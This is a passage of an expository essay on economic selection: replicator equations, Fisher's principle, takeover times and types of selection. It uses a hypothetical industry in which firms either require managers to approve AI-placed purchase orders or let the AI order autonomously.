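# Replicator dynamics, Fisher's principle and the Price equation in economic selection

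## How competition can spread a practice without anyone choosing it

Economic selection is the process by which some firms, and their ways of working, come to account for more of an industry's output while others shrink or close. Economists who study it treat an industry as a population whose make-up changes over time, and they take much of their mathematics from evolutionary biology. Their models usually describe how practices spread or die out. A practice is a way of running a firm, or part of one, that the firm can keep, drop or copy, such as a rule for setting prices or a policy on who must approve a purchase.

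In a hypothetical industry, ten firms all use AI to manage their purchasing. In five of them, a manager must approve every order the AI proposes. The other five let the AI place orders alone. This is autonomous AI operation, in which AI runs a business function without human approval of its individual decisions. It is narrower than using AI, which all ten firms do. The only other difference between the two groups is that the autonomous firms are smaller and together make only 20% of the industry's output. How could their share grow to 90%?

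Firms that order without approval might grow faster. If ordering this way is cheaper or quicker, they may earn more, build more capacity and win customers. The share of output produced under approval will then fall, even if the managers of the approving firms still believe approval is wise and keep requiring it.

A practice can also spread by copying, as when managers at a firm with an approval rule see a rival doing well and drop the rule. Copying requires a firm to change its practice, but autonomous firms can outgrow the rest without any firm changing.

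New firms can also bring in the practice. Founders who have never had an approval step may see no reason to add one, and as older firms close, the mix changes even if no surviving firm changes its own practice. New firms usually start small, so their entry shifts little output to the practice until they grow.

People make decisions in each of these routes, but nobody decides for the whole industry. A manager who drops the approval rule chooses for one firm, and a customer who switches supplier for a lower price may not know that the rule exists. A rise in the autonomous share from 20% to 40% could come from any of the routes, and telling which requires following individual firms. *Creative Destruction and the Measurement of Productivity Change* (Metcalfe and Ramlogan, 2006) similarly sorts every change in a population into changes in its membership (by entry, exit, merger or break-up), in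 the members' own characteristics, or in their relative weights.

### Shares, averages and fitness

A firm's market share is the fraction of the industry's output it produces, and a practice's market share is the combined share of the firms that use it. Five of the ten firms run autonomously, but they are small, so the practice's market share is 20%.

The same distinction applies to averages. Suppose the approving firms grow by 2% a year and the autonomous ones by 7%. The average growth rate is 4.5% if each firm counts once, but the industry's output grows by only 3% because four fifths of it comes from the slower group. That 3% is the share-weighted average, in which each firm counts in proportion to its size, and it is the benchmark for selection. A firm gains share if it grows faster than 3% and loses share if it grows more slowly, even if its sales rise every year. After one year the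 autonomous firms have gone from 20% of output to about 20.8%.

Variance measures how widely the members of a population differ. It is the average squared distance from the mean, again weighted by share. If all ten firms grew at the same rate, whether 3% or 30%, the variance of growth would be zero and no firm's share would change. Metcalfe and Ramlogan argue more generally that an economy in which everyone behaves identically cannot develop.

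Covariance measures how two quantities vary together. If each order takes an hour of a manager's time at an approving firm and none at an autonomous firm, the share-weighted average is 48 minutes. A year later it is about 47.5 minutes, although no firm has changed its procedure. The average fell because review time and growth have a negative covariance, meaning that firms with longer review times grew more slowly. A positive covariance would have raised the average, and a covariance of zero would have left it unchanged. Andersen, in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*, reserves the word selection for this kind of movement, in which firms that differ in some characteristic grow at different rates. Learning, innovation and imitation can also move the average, by changing the firms themselves.

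The remaining term, fitness, means a firm's growth rate in these models, not how well the firm is managed or how much good it does. Even low costs do not guarantee high fitness. *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2016) describes an industry in which growing firms have to offer higher wages to attract staff. Expansion then raises a firm's unit costs, so the firm with the lowest costs may not be the one growing fastest. An efficient firm also has low fitness if its owners take out the profit and never expand. A practice that saves money by shifting risk on to customers or the public can have high fitness while the firms that use it keep growing.

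If fitness just means growth, then the fittest firms grow fastest by definition. The substantive claim is that some identifiable characteristic, such as the absence of an approval step, is associated with faster growth and helps to cause it. Evidence can support or refute this claim.

### From Alchian to Metcalfe

The modern form of the argument grew out of a long dispute about whether businesspeople behave as textbooks describe. The dispute followed a 1939 report by the economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch that firms set prices by a rule of thumb based on full costs, not by the marginal calculations of economic theory. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that what managers think they are doing matters much less than both sides supposed.

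Armen Alchian argued that under uncertainty, "maximise profit" does not tell a manager which action to pick, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. Competition still selects among firms, because those that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers' reasoning. To survive, a firm has to do better than its actual competitors, but it can still fall far short of the best that anyone could do.

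Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, because travellers on the other roads will run out of petrol. If the petrol is moved to a different road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed route.

Suppose wages rise, and every businessman surveyed says he has not adjusted his workforce. Even if they are all telling the truth, the industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls, because firms that happened to use less labour relative to capital now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive. Similarly, if every approving firm of the ten firms said in a survey that it intends to keep approval, that would be no evidence that approval will keep its share of the market.

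Alchian warned against treating survival as evidence of merit, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won equally often. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and perhaps a dozen after a thousand years, with heirs taking over. A firm's survival for a century therefore proves little about its methods unless one knows how many firms started out. Similarly, a few early successes among autonomous firms do not show that autonomy caused them.

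Alchian's article describes all three routes. Better-placed firms grow and become the prevailing type, new firms may enter, and managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Alchian thought that uncertainty made copying especially attractive, partly because it spares managers decisions that others might later blame them for. He saw conventional markups and standard accounting ratios as imitation that had become customary. Copies are often inexact, and an inexact copy can turn out to be an improvement that others then copy.

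Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, notes that Alchian never made clear what plays the part of heredity in a firm, and that critics, starting with the economist Edith Penrose, considered this a serious weakness. If a firm that grew this year might behave quite differently next year, its growth would not spread any particular practice. Alchian replied to Penrose that his theory did not depend on biology, and that he had included the comparison only because readers of a draft found it helpful. Levallois thinks the reasoning was statistical, closer to the physics of gases, in which molecules move erratically while pressure and temperature stay predictable. That seems a fair reading of Alchian's article, but it does not answer Penrose's objection, because selection can accumulate only if something about the firm lasts.

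Milton Friedman used the idea differently in a 1953 essay on method, arguing that economists may as well assume that firms maximise profit. Friedman's reason was that firms need not calculate like the firms in textbooks, because those that happen to act as profit-maximisers will prosper and expand while the others lose resources. This is a much stronger claim about selection than Alchian's. In Alchian's account, firms survived by doing better than their actual rivals. Alchian doubted that behaviour would converge on the best possible action, because selection can only favour actions that firms have tried. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls examining Friedman's claim with simple models of an industry under selection, in a doctoral dissertation finished in 1964. Whether the claim held depended on several assumptions that Friedman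 had not mentioned.

Research on how large organisations work gave an answer to the question of what lasts. Economists and organisation theorists at the Carnegie Institute of Technology had found that firms making everyday decisions about prices and output followed standard operating procedures and rarely weighed alternatives case by case. Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson built this into a theory of whole industries. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982), firms want profit but do not maximise it. Each has a set of capabilities and decision rules, searches from time to time for better ones, and may find them by imitating a competitor. The most profitable firms tend to drive out the rest. Nelson and Winter called the lasting patterns of behaviour routines. Routines play the same role as heredity in biology, because a firm that expands keeps doing roughly what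 it did before on a larger scale.

The book's simulations also gave an early sign that growth and copying interact. Success led to further success, so industries that began with equal-sized firms tended to become concentrated. Concentration rose less when firms searched mainly by imitating than when they searched by innovating, as one would expect if copying narrows the differences that cause firms to grow unequally.

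Winter distinguishes the procedure an organisation prescribes from the behaviour it repeats, and counts only the behaviour as the routine. For example, if a firm's manual requires human approval but its managers click "approve" on every order without reading it, the firm's results may closely resemble those of its autonomous rivals.

This work still lacked a compact statement of how fast selection moves. The economist Stanley Metcalfe found one in the work of R. A. Fisher, the British statistician and biologist whose methods Alchian had studied as a student. In 1930, Fisher had shown for genes that the speed of evolutionary change depends on the variance within the population. Metcalfe's *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (1994) applied the same reasoning to competing firms. According to Holm and colleagues, Metcalfe turned a theorem about genetics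 into a general principle: in a constant environment, selection changes the average behaviour of a population at a rate that depends on how varied its members are. The principle applies to firms only if they differ, their differences last, and their environment stays constant.

### Favoured, but how fast?

Showing that selection favours a practice establishes only the direction of change. In the ten-firm industry, the autonomous firms grow five percentage points a year faster than the approving ones. Economists would consider that gap large if it lasted, but it shifted less than one per cent of the market in the first year.

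Takeover time, the usual measure of how fast a practice spreads, is the time it takes to go from 10% of the market to 90%. At 10%, autonomous firms produce one unit of output for every nine from approving firms, and at 90% they produce nine for every one, so the ratio of their output to that of approving firms has to rise 81-fold. If autonomous firms grow by 7% a year and approving firms by 2%, this ratio rises by just under 5% a year and the takeover lasts about 92 years. If autonomous firms grow by 6% instead, it lasts about 114 years. If they could grow by 52%, it would last about 11. The replicator equation, the standard rule for how market shares change with relative growth, generalizes this arithmetic.

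Copying can greatly shorten these times, because a firm can change an approval rule much faster than a rival can build enough capacity to replace that firm. But a long takeover may never finish, because selection pressures change over long periods. Andersen notes that this is partly because each industry's environment consists largely of other industries that are also changing. Over 92 years, wages, laws and the technology itself would all change, and a five-point advantage could shrink or reverse long before the practice reached 90%. For autonomous AI operation, the size and duration of the growth gap and how readily other firms copy the practice all matter as much as the gap's sign.

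## How market shares follow relative growth

The replicator equation follows from the definition of a market share. Let qᵢ be the output of firm i and Q the output of the whole industry, so that the firm's share is sᵢ = qᵢ/Q. If the firm's output grows at the rate gᵢ, the industry's output grows at ḡ, the share-weighted average of all the firms' rates. A ratio grows at the rate of its top minus the rate of its bottom, so the share grows at gᵢ − ḡ. Its change per unit of time is therefore

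dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

A firm's change in share depends on its current share, sᵢ, as much as on the term in brackets. A firm with 40% of the market that grows one percentage point a year faster than average gains 0.4 points of share a year, while a firm with 1% that grows 20 points faster gains only 0.2.

The equation depends only on relative growth, so it does not determine the industry's size. Silverberg and Verspagen (1995) point out in *Evolutionary Theorizing on Economic Growth* that size needs a separate equation.

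Company accounts come year by year, and for yearly data the equation becomes

sᵢ′ = sᵢwᵢ

where sᵢ′ is next year's share and wᵢ is relative fitness, the firm's growth factor (1 + gᵢ) divided by the average growth factor (1 + ḡ). In the ten-firm industry, the autonomous firms' relative fitness is 1.07/1.03, or about 1.039, and that of the approving firms is about 0.990.

So far this is only arithmetic, and it holds for any fixed set of firms, whether they grow through skill, luck or subsidy.

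### Two rival practices

Suppose every firm in an industry uses one of two practices. Let x be the market share of autonomous operation and d the growth gap, the growth rate of the autonomous firms minus that of the approving ones. The average growth rate lies below the autonomous firms' rate by (1 − x)d, because a fraction 1 − x of the industry grows more slowly by d. The replicator equation then reduces to

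dx/dt = x(1 − x)d

If autonomous operation has a 20% share and grows five percentage points a year faster than its rivals, its share rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 5, or 0.8 points a year. The gain peaks at 1.25 points a year, when its share is 50%. It is only about 0.05 points at a share of 1%, because the faster-growing firms produce little of the output, and at 99%, because rivals have little share left to lose.

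The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow the ratio r = x/(1 − x), the output of autonomous firms for each unit from approving firms. Its top grows faster than its bottom by d, so r itself grows at the constant rate d. If it starts at r₀, it equals r₀e^(dt) after t years, and turning it back into a share gives

x(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−dt)/r₀)

This is the logistic curve, a stretched S that starts slowly, steepens and flattens out. The takeover time is now easy to find. Since r has to rise 81-fold, the time T satisfies e^(dT) = 81 and

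T = ln(81)/d ≈ 4.4/d

Halving the growth gap doubles the takeover time. A takeover takes about 220 years when the gap is 2% a year, about 44 years when it is 10%, and about 9 years when it is 50%.

For a gap of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 88 years, slightly less than the 92 years that yearly compounding gave for firms growing at 7% and 2%. The formula treats growth as continuous, and the equivalent continuous rates are only about 4.8 points apart. The discrepancy becomes proportionally larger as growth speeds up. With firms growing at 52% and 2% a year, the change takes 11 years, while the formula gives 9.

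The takeover time begins at a 10% market share, and a new practice may take a long time to reach that share. To grow from 1% to 10% of the market, it needs an 11-fold rise in r. Growing from 0.1% to 10% requires a 111-fold rise, which takes longer than the takeover itself.

| Growth gap (d) | 0.1% to 10% | 1% to 10% | 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 235 years | 120 years | 220 years |
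| 10% a year | 47 years | 24 years | 44 years |
| 50% a year | 9.4 years | 4.8 years | 8.8 years |

Every further tenfold cut in the starting share adds about 2.3/d years. The practice is easy to overlook during this early period, because even with a growth gap of 50%, its market share rises only from 0.1% to about 0.16% in a year. The smooth curve is also least reliable at this stage, since a practice this rare may belong to one or two firms, and a single bankruptcy or large contract could outweigh the growth gap.

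Because the logarithm of r rises in a straight line with slope d, two observations of a practice's share are enough to estimate d roughly. If autonomous operation went from 2% to 3% of an industry in a year, d would be about 42%. But that figure would strictly be a growth gap only if no firm had copied the practice or entered the industry with it.

### From animal contests to competing firms

The equation came to economics from biology. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to describe which mixes of fighting strategies could persist in an animal population, but they did not explain how a population moves from one mix to another. Taylor and Jonker (1978) explained this in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. They assumed that each animal uses one strategy all its life and passes it on to its offspring, and that the users of each strategy multiply exponentially.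 Differentiating each strategy's share of the population gave them the replicator equation, in continuous and step-by-step forms. In their version, a strategy's fitness may depend on how common each strategy is. The logistic curve is the special case in which the fitness gap stays constant.

Fontanelli (2023), in *Theories of market selection*, credits Taylor and Jonker with the first formal statement of replicator dynamics, while Silverberg and Verspagen trace the idea to Fisher's 1930 work. The two views are compatible if Fisher had the essential idea and Taylor and Jonker later stated it in general form.

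Taylor and Jonker noted that a successful strategy might spread because individuals switch to it or because its users leave more offspring. They based their equation only on the second process.

Economists needed a market counterpart to offspring. Silverberg and Verspagen describe two solutions. In some models, customers move towards firms with more competitive products, where competitiveness may combine price, quality, delivery time and advertising. In others, all firms sell the same product at the same price, but those with lower costs earn more profit and expand faster. Metcalfe's 1994 model is the second type. Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019) write in *Replicator dynamics in value chains* that it typically needs a market with a single price and firms that put their profits into new capacity. How reliably firms reinvest in this way is an empirical question.

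Silverberg, Dosi and Orsenigo (1988) presented an influential early model of the competitiveness type in *Innovation, Diversity and Diffusion*. In their model, a firm's share changes in proportion to the difference between its competitiveness and the industry average, multiplied by a parameter for market conditions. In *Apresentação*, an introduction to a Brazilian reprint of the article, Porcile Meirelles (2012) explains that this parameter represents the formal and informal rules of competition. When these rules keep firms from using their advantage, as an informal agreement against price wars might, the market concentrates more slowly.

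The model also goes beyond the bare replicator equation by having firms invest in successive generations of equipment, get better at using a new technology with practice, and benefit from what others in the industry have learned. How a new technology spreads then depends partly on how hard it is to imitate. If the knowledge is tacit and easy to protect, Porcile Meirelles notes, the technology spreads mainly because its users displace the laggards, whereas it spreads mainly through learning if followers can catch up quickly.

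In their simulations, Silverberg and colleagues found that the new technology spread along a roughly logistic curve, even while individual firms gained and lost share in a complicated pattern. Both the two-practice equation and a model with learning and spillovers can produce an S-shaped curve, so the shape alone is poor evidence that differential growth is responsible.

### Competitiveness in place of growth

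Many later industry models use a version known as the quasi-replicator. Fontanelli gives its typical form as

sᵢ′ = sᵢ[1 + χ(aᵢ − ā)/ā]

Here aᵢ is the firm's competitiveness, often measured as productivity, and ā is the average weighted by market share. The term in square brackets takes the place of relative fitness. The number χ (chi) sets how strongly the market responds to a difference in competitiveness. Fontanelli suggests it may reflect the cost of searching for and switching to another supplier, or customers' poor knowledge of prices.

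Suppose the autonomous firms produce 120 units per worker and the approving firms 100. If the autonomous firms have 20% of the market, the average is 104, and they are about 15% above it. If χ is 0.25, their share rises to 20.8% in a year, just as it did when they grew by 7% and the others by 2%. If χ is 1, it rises to 23.1%, and if χ is zero, it does not change. With the same productivity lead, the takeover would take nearly a century if χ is 0.25 and about 24 years if χ is 1. Estimating the takeover time therefore requires measuring how the market responds, as well as how much more productive the practice makes firms.

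The "quasi" refers to a minimum market share. Under the pure replicator equation, a failing firm's share shrinks forever without reaching zero. Many industry models remove a firm once its share falls below some minimum, which Fontanelli interprets as the smallest size that can cover the fixed costs of production. This rule removes failing firms, but it could also remove a small firm with a superior practice before it has had time to grow.

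Fontanelli contrasts this family of models with two others. In equilibrium models such as Marc Melitz's (2003) model of international trade, a firm pays a fixed cost to enter, finds out how productive it is, and produces only if it expects to cover its costs. Firms below a productivity threshold stay out or close. Among the survivors, productivity determines size, whereas in the quasi-replicator it determines growth. A more productive firm is therefore larger in equilibrium but need not be gaining market share. Economists typically use these models to compare an industry's settled state before and after a change, such as a cut in tariffs. This works well for studying where an industry ends up, but it usually leaves out the decades in between, which a takeover time measures.

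Random-growth models go back to Robert Gibrat, who in 1931 treated each firm's growth rate as a random draw unrelated to its size. Herbert Simon and Charles Bonini later added a form of competition. Their market resembles an urn in which every firm has balls of its own colour. Each draw represents a piece of business, won by the firm whose colour comes up, and the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Large firms win more often, but only in proportion to their size, so every firm has the same expected growth rate. Firms that start out equal still become very unequal, because each early win makes later wins more likely.

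In terms of the replicator equation, the expected growth gap in such a model is zero, so the model is a useful benchmark for distinguishing selection from the kind of luck Alchian warned about.

The expected effect of tougher competition also depends on the model. In the equilibrium models that Fontanelli surveys, more competition generally goes with less concentration. In quasi-replicator models, tougher competition means a higher χ, so customers move sooner to the leading firms and concentration rises.

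### What the formula assumes

The 4.4/d rule assumes that firms compete in the same market, but industry statistics rarely match markets. Fontanelli gives the example of a trade category for string instruments that covers both violins and guitars. If guitars come into fashion, guitar makers will gain share of the category without taking customers from violin makers. Cantner and colleagues report that tests of the replicator equation on whole industries have mostly given weak or mixed results, but a study of the much narrower German market for compact cars found that models offering better quality for their price gained share as expected.

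Even within one market, a firm's growth may depend on its partners. Cantner and colleagues simulated suppliers tied to particular customers, with each supplier producing whatever its customer needed. Inefficient suppliers with efficient customers gained share, while efficient suppliers with inefficient customers lost it. Selection among suppliers returned once firms could change partners.

The growth gap also has to last. But it can change even if every firm grows at a constant rate, because the fastest-growing autonomous firms gradually make up more of the autonomous group and raise its average growth. The gap can also change as the practice becomes more common.

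The formula also leaves out entry and switching. If an approving firm with 10% of the market dropped its approval rule, the autonomous share in the ten-firm industry would immediately rise from 20% to 30%. The five-point growth gap alone would take about 11 years to produce the same rise.

If all these conditions held indefinitely, the market would end in monopoly unless two or more firms tied exactly for the fastest growth. With constant growth rates, the ratio of a slower firm's share to the leader's shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates, so the slower firm's share tends to zero. The same reasoning applies among the firms that use a winning practice. If five autonomous firms start out equal and one grows half a percentage point a year faster than the other four, it will eventually take the whole market, but it would need about 700 years to go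 from a fifth of the group's output to nine tenths.

Few modellers regard this as a forecast. As Fontanelli notes, they usually combine the quasi-replicator with learning by existing firms and the entry of new ones, which keep changing which firm is fittest before any leader can take the whole market. The replicator equation cannot introduce anything new by itself. If no firm uses a practice, its share x is zero and stays at zero, however large its advantage would have been.

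## Fisher's principle: variance sets the speed of selection, and selection uses it up

The replicator equation gives the change in each firm's market share. Adding these up shows how the industry's average growth rate changes.

The average is ḡ = Σsᵢgᵢ, where Σ means a sum over all firms. If every firm keeps growing at its own constant rate, the average can change only because the shares change, so

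dḡ/dt = Σgᵢ(dsᵢ/dt) = Σsᵢgᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

The terms sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ) are the changes in share, and they add up to zero because one firm's gain is another's loss. Subtracting ḡ times their sum therefore makes no difference, and the result is

dḡ/dt = Σsᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)² = Var(g)

Under Fisher's principle, selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the share-weighted variance of fitness, provided each firm's fitness stays constant. Variance cannot be negative, so under this condition average fitness never falls. It stays constant only when all firms in the market grow at the same rate.

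The deviations are squared because a firm's gap from the average has two effects. A firm that grows four points faster than average gains share in proportion to that gap, and each unit of share it gains raises the average in proportion to the gap as well. Doubling every gap therefore makes the average rise four times as fast.

In the ten-firm industry, a fifth of output grows four percentage points faster than the 3% average and the rest grows one point slower. The variance of growth rates is 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 1² = 4 squared percentage points, or 0.0004 in decimals. Average growth therefore rises by 0.04 percentage points a year, from 3% to 3.04%.

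With yearly data, we must divide the variance by the average growth factor, here 1.03, which gives a rise of 0.039 points. Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025) argue in *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* that Fisher's result is strictly wrong if fitness means the factor by which a population multiplies in a generation. It is right for a continuous growth rate, which is what Fisher meant.

### Which variance counts

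The same steps work for any characteristic z, such as unit cost or the time managers spend reviewing orders. If each firm's own z stays fixed, the average changes at the rate

dz̄/dt = Σsᵢzᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ) = Cov(g, z) = b × Var(z)

Here b is the slope of the line that best fits growth against z. When z is profitability, this slope is the pass-through, β. In *The signs of change in economic evolution*, Andersen and Holm (2014) describe the variance as the fuel for selection and the slope as the intensity with which selection exploits it. If either is zero, selection does not change the average.

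Review time is 60 minutes an order at the approving firms and zero at the autonomous ones, so its variance is 0.2 × 48² + 0.8 × 12², or 576 squared minutes. The approving firms grow five percentage points slower, a slope of −5/60 of a point per minute. Multiplying the variance by the slope gives −48, and dividing by 100 to convert percentage points to decimals gives a fall in average review time of 0.48 minutes a year. This matches the earlier drop from 48 minutes to about 47.5.

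Variance in growth that is unrelated to a practice doesn't help it spread. Suppose that location also affects growth, so that half the output in each group comes from firms growing 10 points faster than their group's average and half from firms growing 10 points slower. The variance of growth jumps from 4 to 104, and average growth rises by 1.04 points a year, but the autonomous share still rises by 0.8 points a year. Almost all of the rise in average growth comes from well-located firms displacing badly located ones within each group. For a practice with share x and growth gap d, the variance that helps it spread is x(1 − x)d².

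Differences in growth must also last if selection is to keep raising average growth. Suppose growth rates in an industry have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20 points in a given year, but the lasting differences have a standard deviation of only 5 points and the rest is luck. With the full variance of 400, Fisher's principle would predict that average growth rises by 4 points a year. Lucky firms gain share, but the next year they grow no faster than other firms on average, so only the lasting variance of 25 matters and average growth rises by 0.25 points a year.

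A practice can also spread because the firms that use it happen to share some other advantage. Suppose the autonomous firms also have newer warehouses, and the warehouses account for all their extra growth. Autonomous operation will still gain market share for as long as the two go together, but an approving firm that adopted it without building a new warehouse would grow no faster.

*The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014) simulates this effect with 100 business units that differ in three characteristics. Growth was fastest at a middle value of one characteristic and increased steadily with the other two. When the first characteristic was strongly correlated with one of the others, its average moved away from the best value, even though higher values slowed growth when the other characteristics were equal. In the paper's example, firms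 with large administrative departments also have high labour costs, so selection for low costs could shrink the average department below its most efficient size.

### Fisher's theorem and Metcalfe's principle

Fisher's original 1930 theorem, which was about genes, equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. Most geneticists took it to describe the whole change in a population's average fitness, and for forty years they could prove that reading only under special conditions.

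Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that Fisher had meant only the part of the change in mean fitness due to natural selection. The rest comes from changes in the environment, which Fisher defined broadly enough to include climate, crowding, rival species and even the effects of particular combinations of genes. This left only the additive effect of each gene, which is the effect a straight line fitted to the data would assign to it.

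On this reading the theorem is correct and very general, but Price found it disappointing. At each moment, selection improves a species for the conditions of a moment earlier. The conditions then change, so fitness measured by any fixed standard need not rise. Price also pointed out that a species' average growth rate must stay close to zero in the long run, because otherwise the species would die out or overrun the earth.

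Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, replies that the theorem's purpose was to separate selection from everything else. Natural selection works without foresight, so a change in next year's conditions cannot be part of what selection does this year. Grafen also proposes a test: a measure of selection should be zero when no organism has a fitness advantage. When a plant population switches to self-fertilisation, its combinations of genes change from year to year, and average height can change with them, although no gene has become more common. Fisher's additive part is zero in this case, as the test requires, but the part that depends on gene combinations is not.

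Price and Grafen mostly disagree about what the theorem is useful for. Grafen has a strong case if the aim is to define natural selection. But Price's complaint matters more for forecasting an industry, because a forecast has to include the changes in conditions that Fisher set aside.

Metcalfe's principle for firms does not need Fisher's restriction to the additive part of the variance, because a firm that expands keeps its whole combination of practices and does not mix them with another firm's. But it requires a constant environment, whereas Fisher's theorem, as Price read it, does not. Metcalfe also examined increasing returns, in which growth makes a firm more efficient and so changes its fitness. Holm and colleagues think the principle's conditions seldom hold, partly because the environment fluctuates and partly because a firm's product market may reward different characteristics from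 its labour market.

*The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) proves a geometric version that does not need constant fitness. It treats the list of market shares as a moving point and defines the square of the point's speed as Σ(dsᵢ/dt)²/sᵢ, so a given change counts for more in a small share. This measure comes from Fisher's work on information in the 1920s. Substituting the replicator equation turns the sum into Σsᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)², the variance of fitness. Variance in fitness therefore always changes the make-up of a population, but does not necessarily improve it. In slides on the theorem, Baez gives the example of a lizard species in which orange males beat blue ones, blue beat yellow, and yellow beat orange. The mix of colours can keep changing without a steady rise in average fitness.

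### How selection changes the variance

Selection changes the variance as well as the average. Applying the replicator equation to the squared deviations gives

dVar(g)/dt = Σsᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)³

The average also changes, but this has no immediate effect on the variance because the deviations above and below the average cancel. The sum on the right is the third central moment, the average cubed deviation. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives great weight to the largest ones. The third moment is therefore positive when a small part of the industry grows far faster than the rest, and negative when a small part lags far behind.

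Selection can thus increase variance for a time. If a few small firms are growing very fast, variance rises as they gain share and falls once they dominate the industry.

The third moment also changes, at a rate that depends on finer details of the distribution's shape. Ahmed and colleagues describe this sequence using cumulants, the first three of which are the mean, the variance and the third central moment. Under constant fitness, each cumulant changes at a rate equal to the next one. The logarithm of the population's total size shows why. Its slope is the average growth rate, that slope changes at a rate equal to the variance, and so on. Knowing today's average and variance is therefore enough to predict the average a moment from now, but not decades ahead. Metcalfe describes a similar dependence on higher moments for firms.

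With only two practices, the variance and third moment of growth rates depend only on x, the market share of the faster-growing practice, and d, the gap between the two growth rates. The variance is x(1 − x)d². The third moment is x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)d³, which is positive while the faster-growing practice has less than half the market and negative once it has more than half. The table gives the results for autonomous firms growing at 7% and approving firms growing at 2%.

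| Autonomous share | Average growth | Variance (squared points) | Yearly rise in average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.05% | 0.25 | 0.0025 points |
| 10% | 2.5% | 2.25 | 0.0225 points |
| 50% | 4.5% | 6.25 | 0.0625 points |
| 90% | 6.5% | 2.25 | 0.0225 points |
| 99% | 6.95% | 0.25 | 0.0025 points |

As the autonomous share goes from 1% to 50%, the variance increases about 25-fold. It then shrinks towards zero as average growth approaches its maximum of 7%, the rate of the fastest firms. If average growth kept rising as fast as it does at the halfway point, it would take another 32 years to reach 6.5%, but it actually takes 44.

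Using up the variance also makes the change harder to reverse. If the last firm using human approval had closed and a new kind of fraud then made approval worth its cost, some manager or founder would have to reintroduce it, because selection alone cannot raise a practice's share from zero.

### Why a normal distribution misleads

Assuming that growth rates follow a normal distribution is a problem because it implies that average growth rises in a straight line forever. Every cumulant of a normal distribution after the variance is zero, so the variance, which sets the speed of selection, never changes.

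Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms of equal size whose growth rates are normally distributed, with an average of 3% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance is 0.0025, so under the formula, average growth would rise by 0.25 points a year and reach 28% after a century. But the fastest firm would typically grow at only about 19%, so after about 65 years the formula's average would exceed the growth rate of every firm in the industry.

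The error comes from the upper tail. A bell curve has no upper limit, so using one implies that small fractions of the industry are already growing at 30%, 50% or 100% a year and will eventually take over. A real industry has a limited number of firms, so its distribution of growth rates ends at the fastest-growing firm.

Smerlak and Youssef (2016), in *Universal Statistics of Selected Values*, showed how much the upper tail of the fitness distribution affects the course of selection. They simulated selection in three populations of a million members each, with the same initial average fitness and variance. They defined fitness as the factor by which a member multiplied in a generation, not as a continuous growth rate. One population had a normal distribution of fitness, another a gamma distribution, which has a longer upper tail, and the third a log-normal distribution, whose upper tail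 is longer still. Average fitness rose at a decreasing rate in the normal population, a roughly constant rate in the gamma population, and an increasing rate in the log-normal population. These patterns broke down once each population began to run out of fitter members.

*Limiting fitness distributions in evolutionary dynamics* (2015) explains that in very large populations, selection alone can keep increasing the variance if the fitness distribution has a fat enough upper tail. In a finite industry, this increase must eventually stop. A long-run forecast therefore depends heavily on the few fastest-growing firms, which are often small and new, with short records for judging whether their growth will last.

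### Selection towards an extreme, a middle or both ends

In the cases so far, more of the favoured characteristic has always meant faster growth. Andersen and Holm call this directional selection, because it moves the average in one direction. They distinguish it from stabilising selection, which removes unusual values and reduces the variance, and diversifying selection, which favours unusual values and increases the variance.

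Their examples come from a factory that pays workers by the piece, where methods that raise output spread from worker to worker. If stacking goods higher always makes work faster, selection is directional and stacks get higher. If a five-minute break every hour is best, breaks converge on five minutes. If there are two good ways to fit a pair of components together, but switching between them prevents workers from specialising, each worker settles on one.

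All three kinds of selection could apply to human approval. Suppose firms differ in the fraction of orders that a manager has to approve. Selection is directional if every cut in that fraction speeds up growth, and stabilising if firms grow fastest when managers approve only the largest 5% of orders. It is diversifying if firms with a mixed system grow slowest, perhaps because they have to pay for both a team of managers and a fully automated process. The average fraction might then stay at 50% for years while the industry splits into firms where managers approve every order and firms where they approve none.

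Andersen and Holm simulated each kind of selection in a population of 1,000 members whose values of the characteristic were evenly spread, with an average of zero and a variance of one. After four rounds of directional selection, the average had risen by 0.69 standard deviations, about two fifths of the way to the highest value in the population, and the variance had fallen to 0.68. Stabilising and diversifying selection both left the average at zero, but stabilising selection cut the variance to 0.45 while diversifying selection raised it to 1.56.

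They then moved the best value for stabilising selection to 0.7 standard deviations above the average. The average rose by 0.59 and the variance fell to 0.39, which looks much like directional selection. A steady decline in human approval would therefore be weak evidence that approval will disappear, because the industry might be moving towards a best level above zero.

Directional selection can also reduce variance, so a fall in variance does not prove that selection is stabilising. In the directional simulation, selection increased the average squared distance from the original mean by 0.16. But variance is measured from the new mean, which was 0.69 away, and this means subtracting 0.69², or about 0.48. Variance therefore fell by 0.32.

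Andersen and Holm recommend telling the types of selection apart by regressing relative fitness on both the characteristic and its squared distance from the average. A nonzero slope on the characteristic indicates directional selection. A negative coefficient on the squared distance indicates stabilising selection, and a positive one indicates diversifying selection.

### Where new variety comes from

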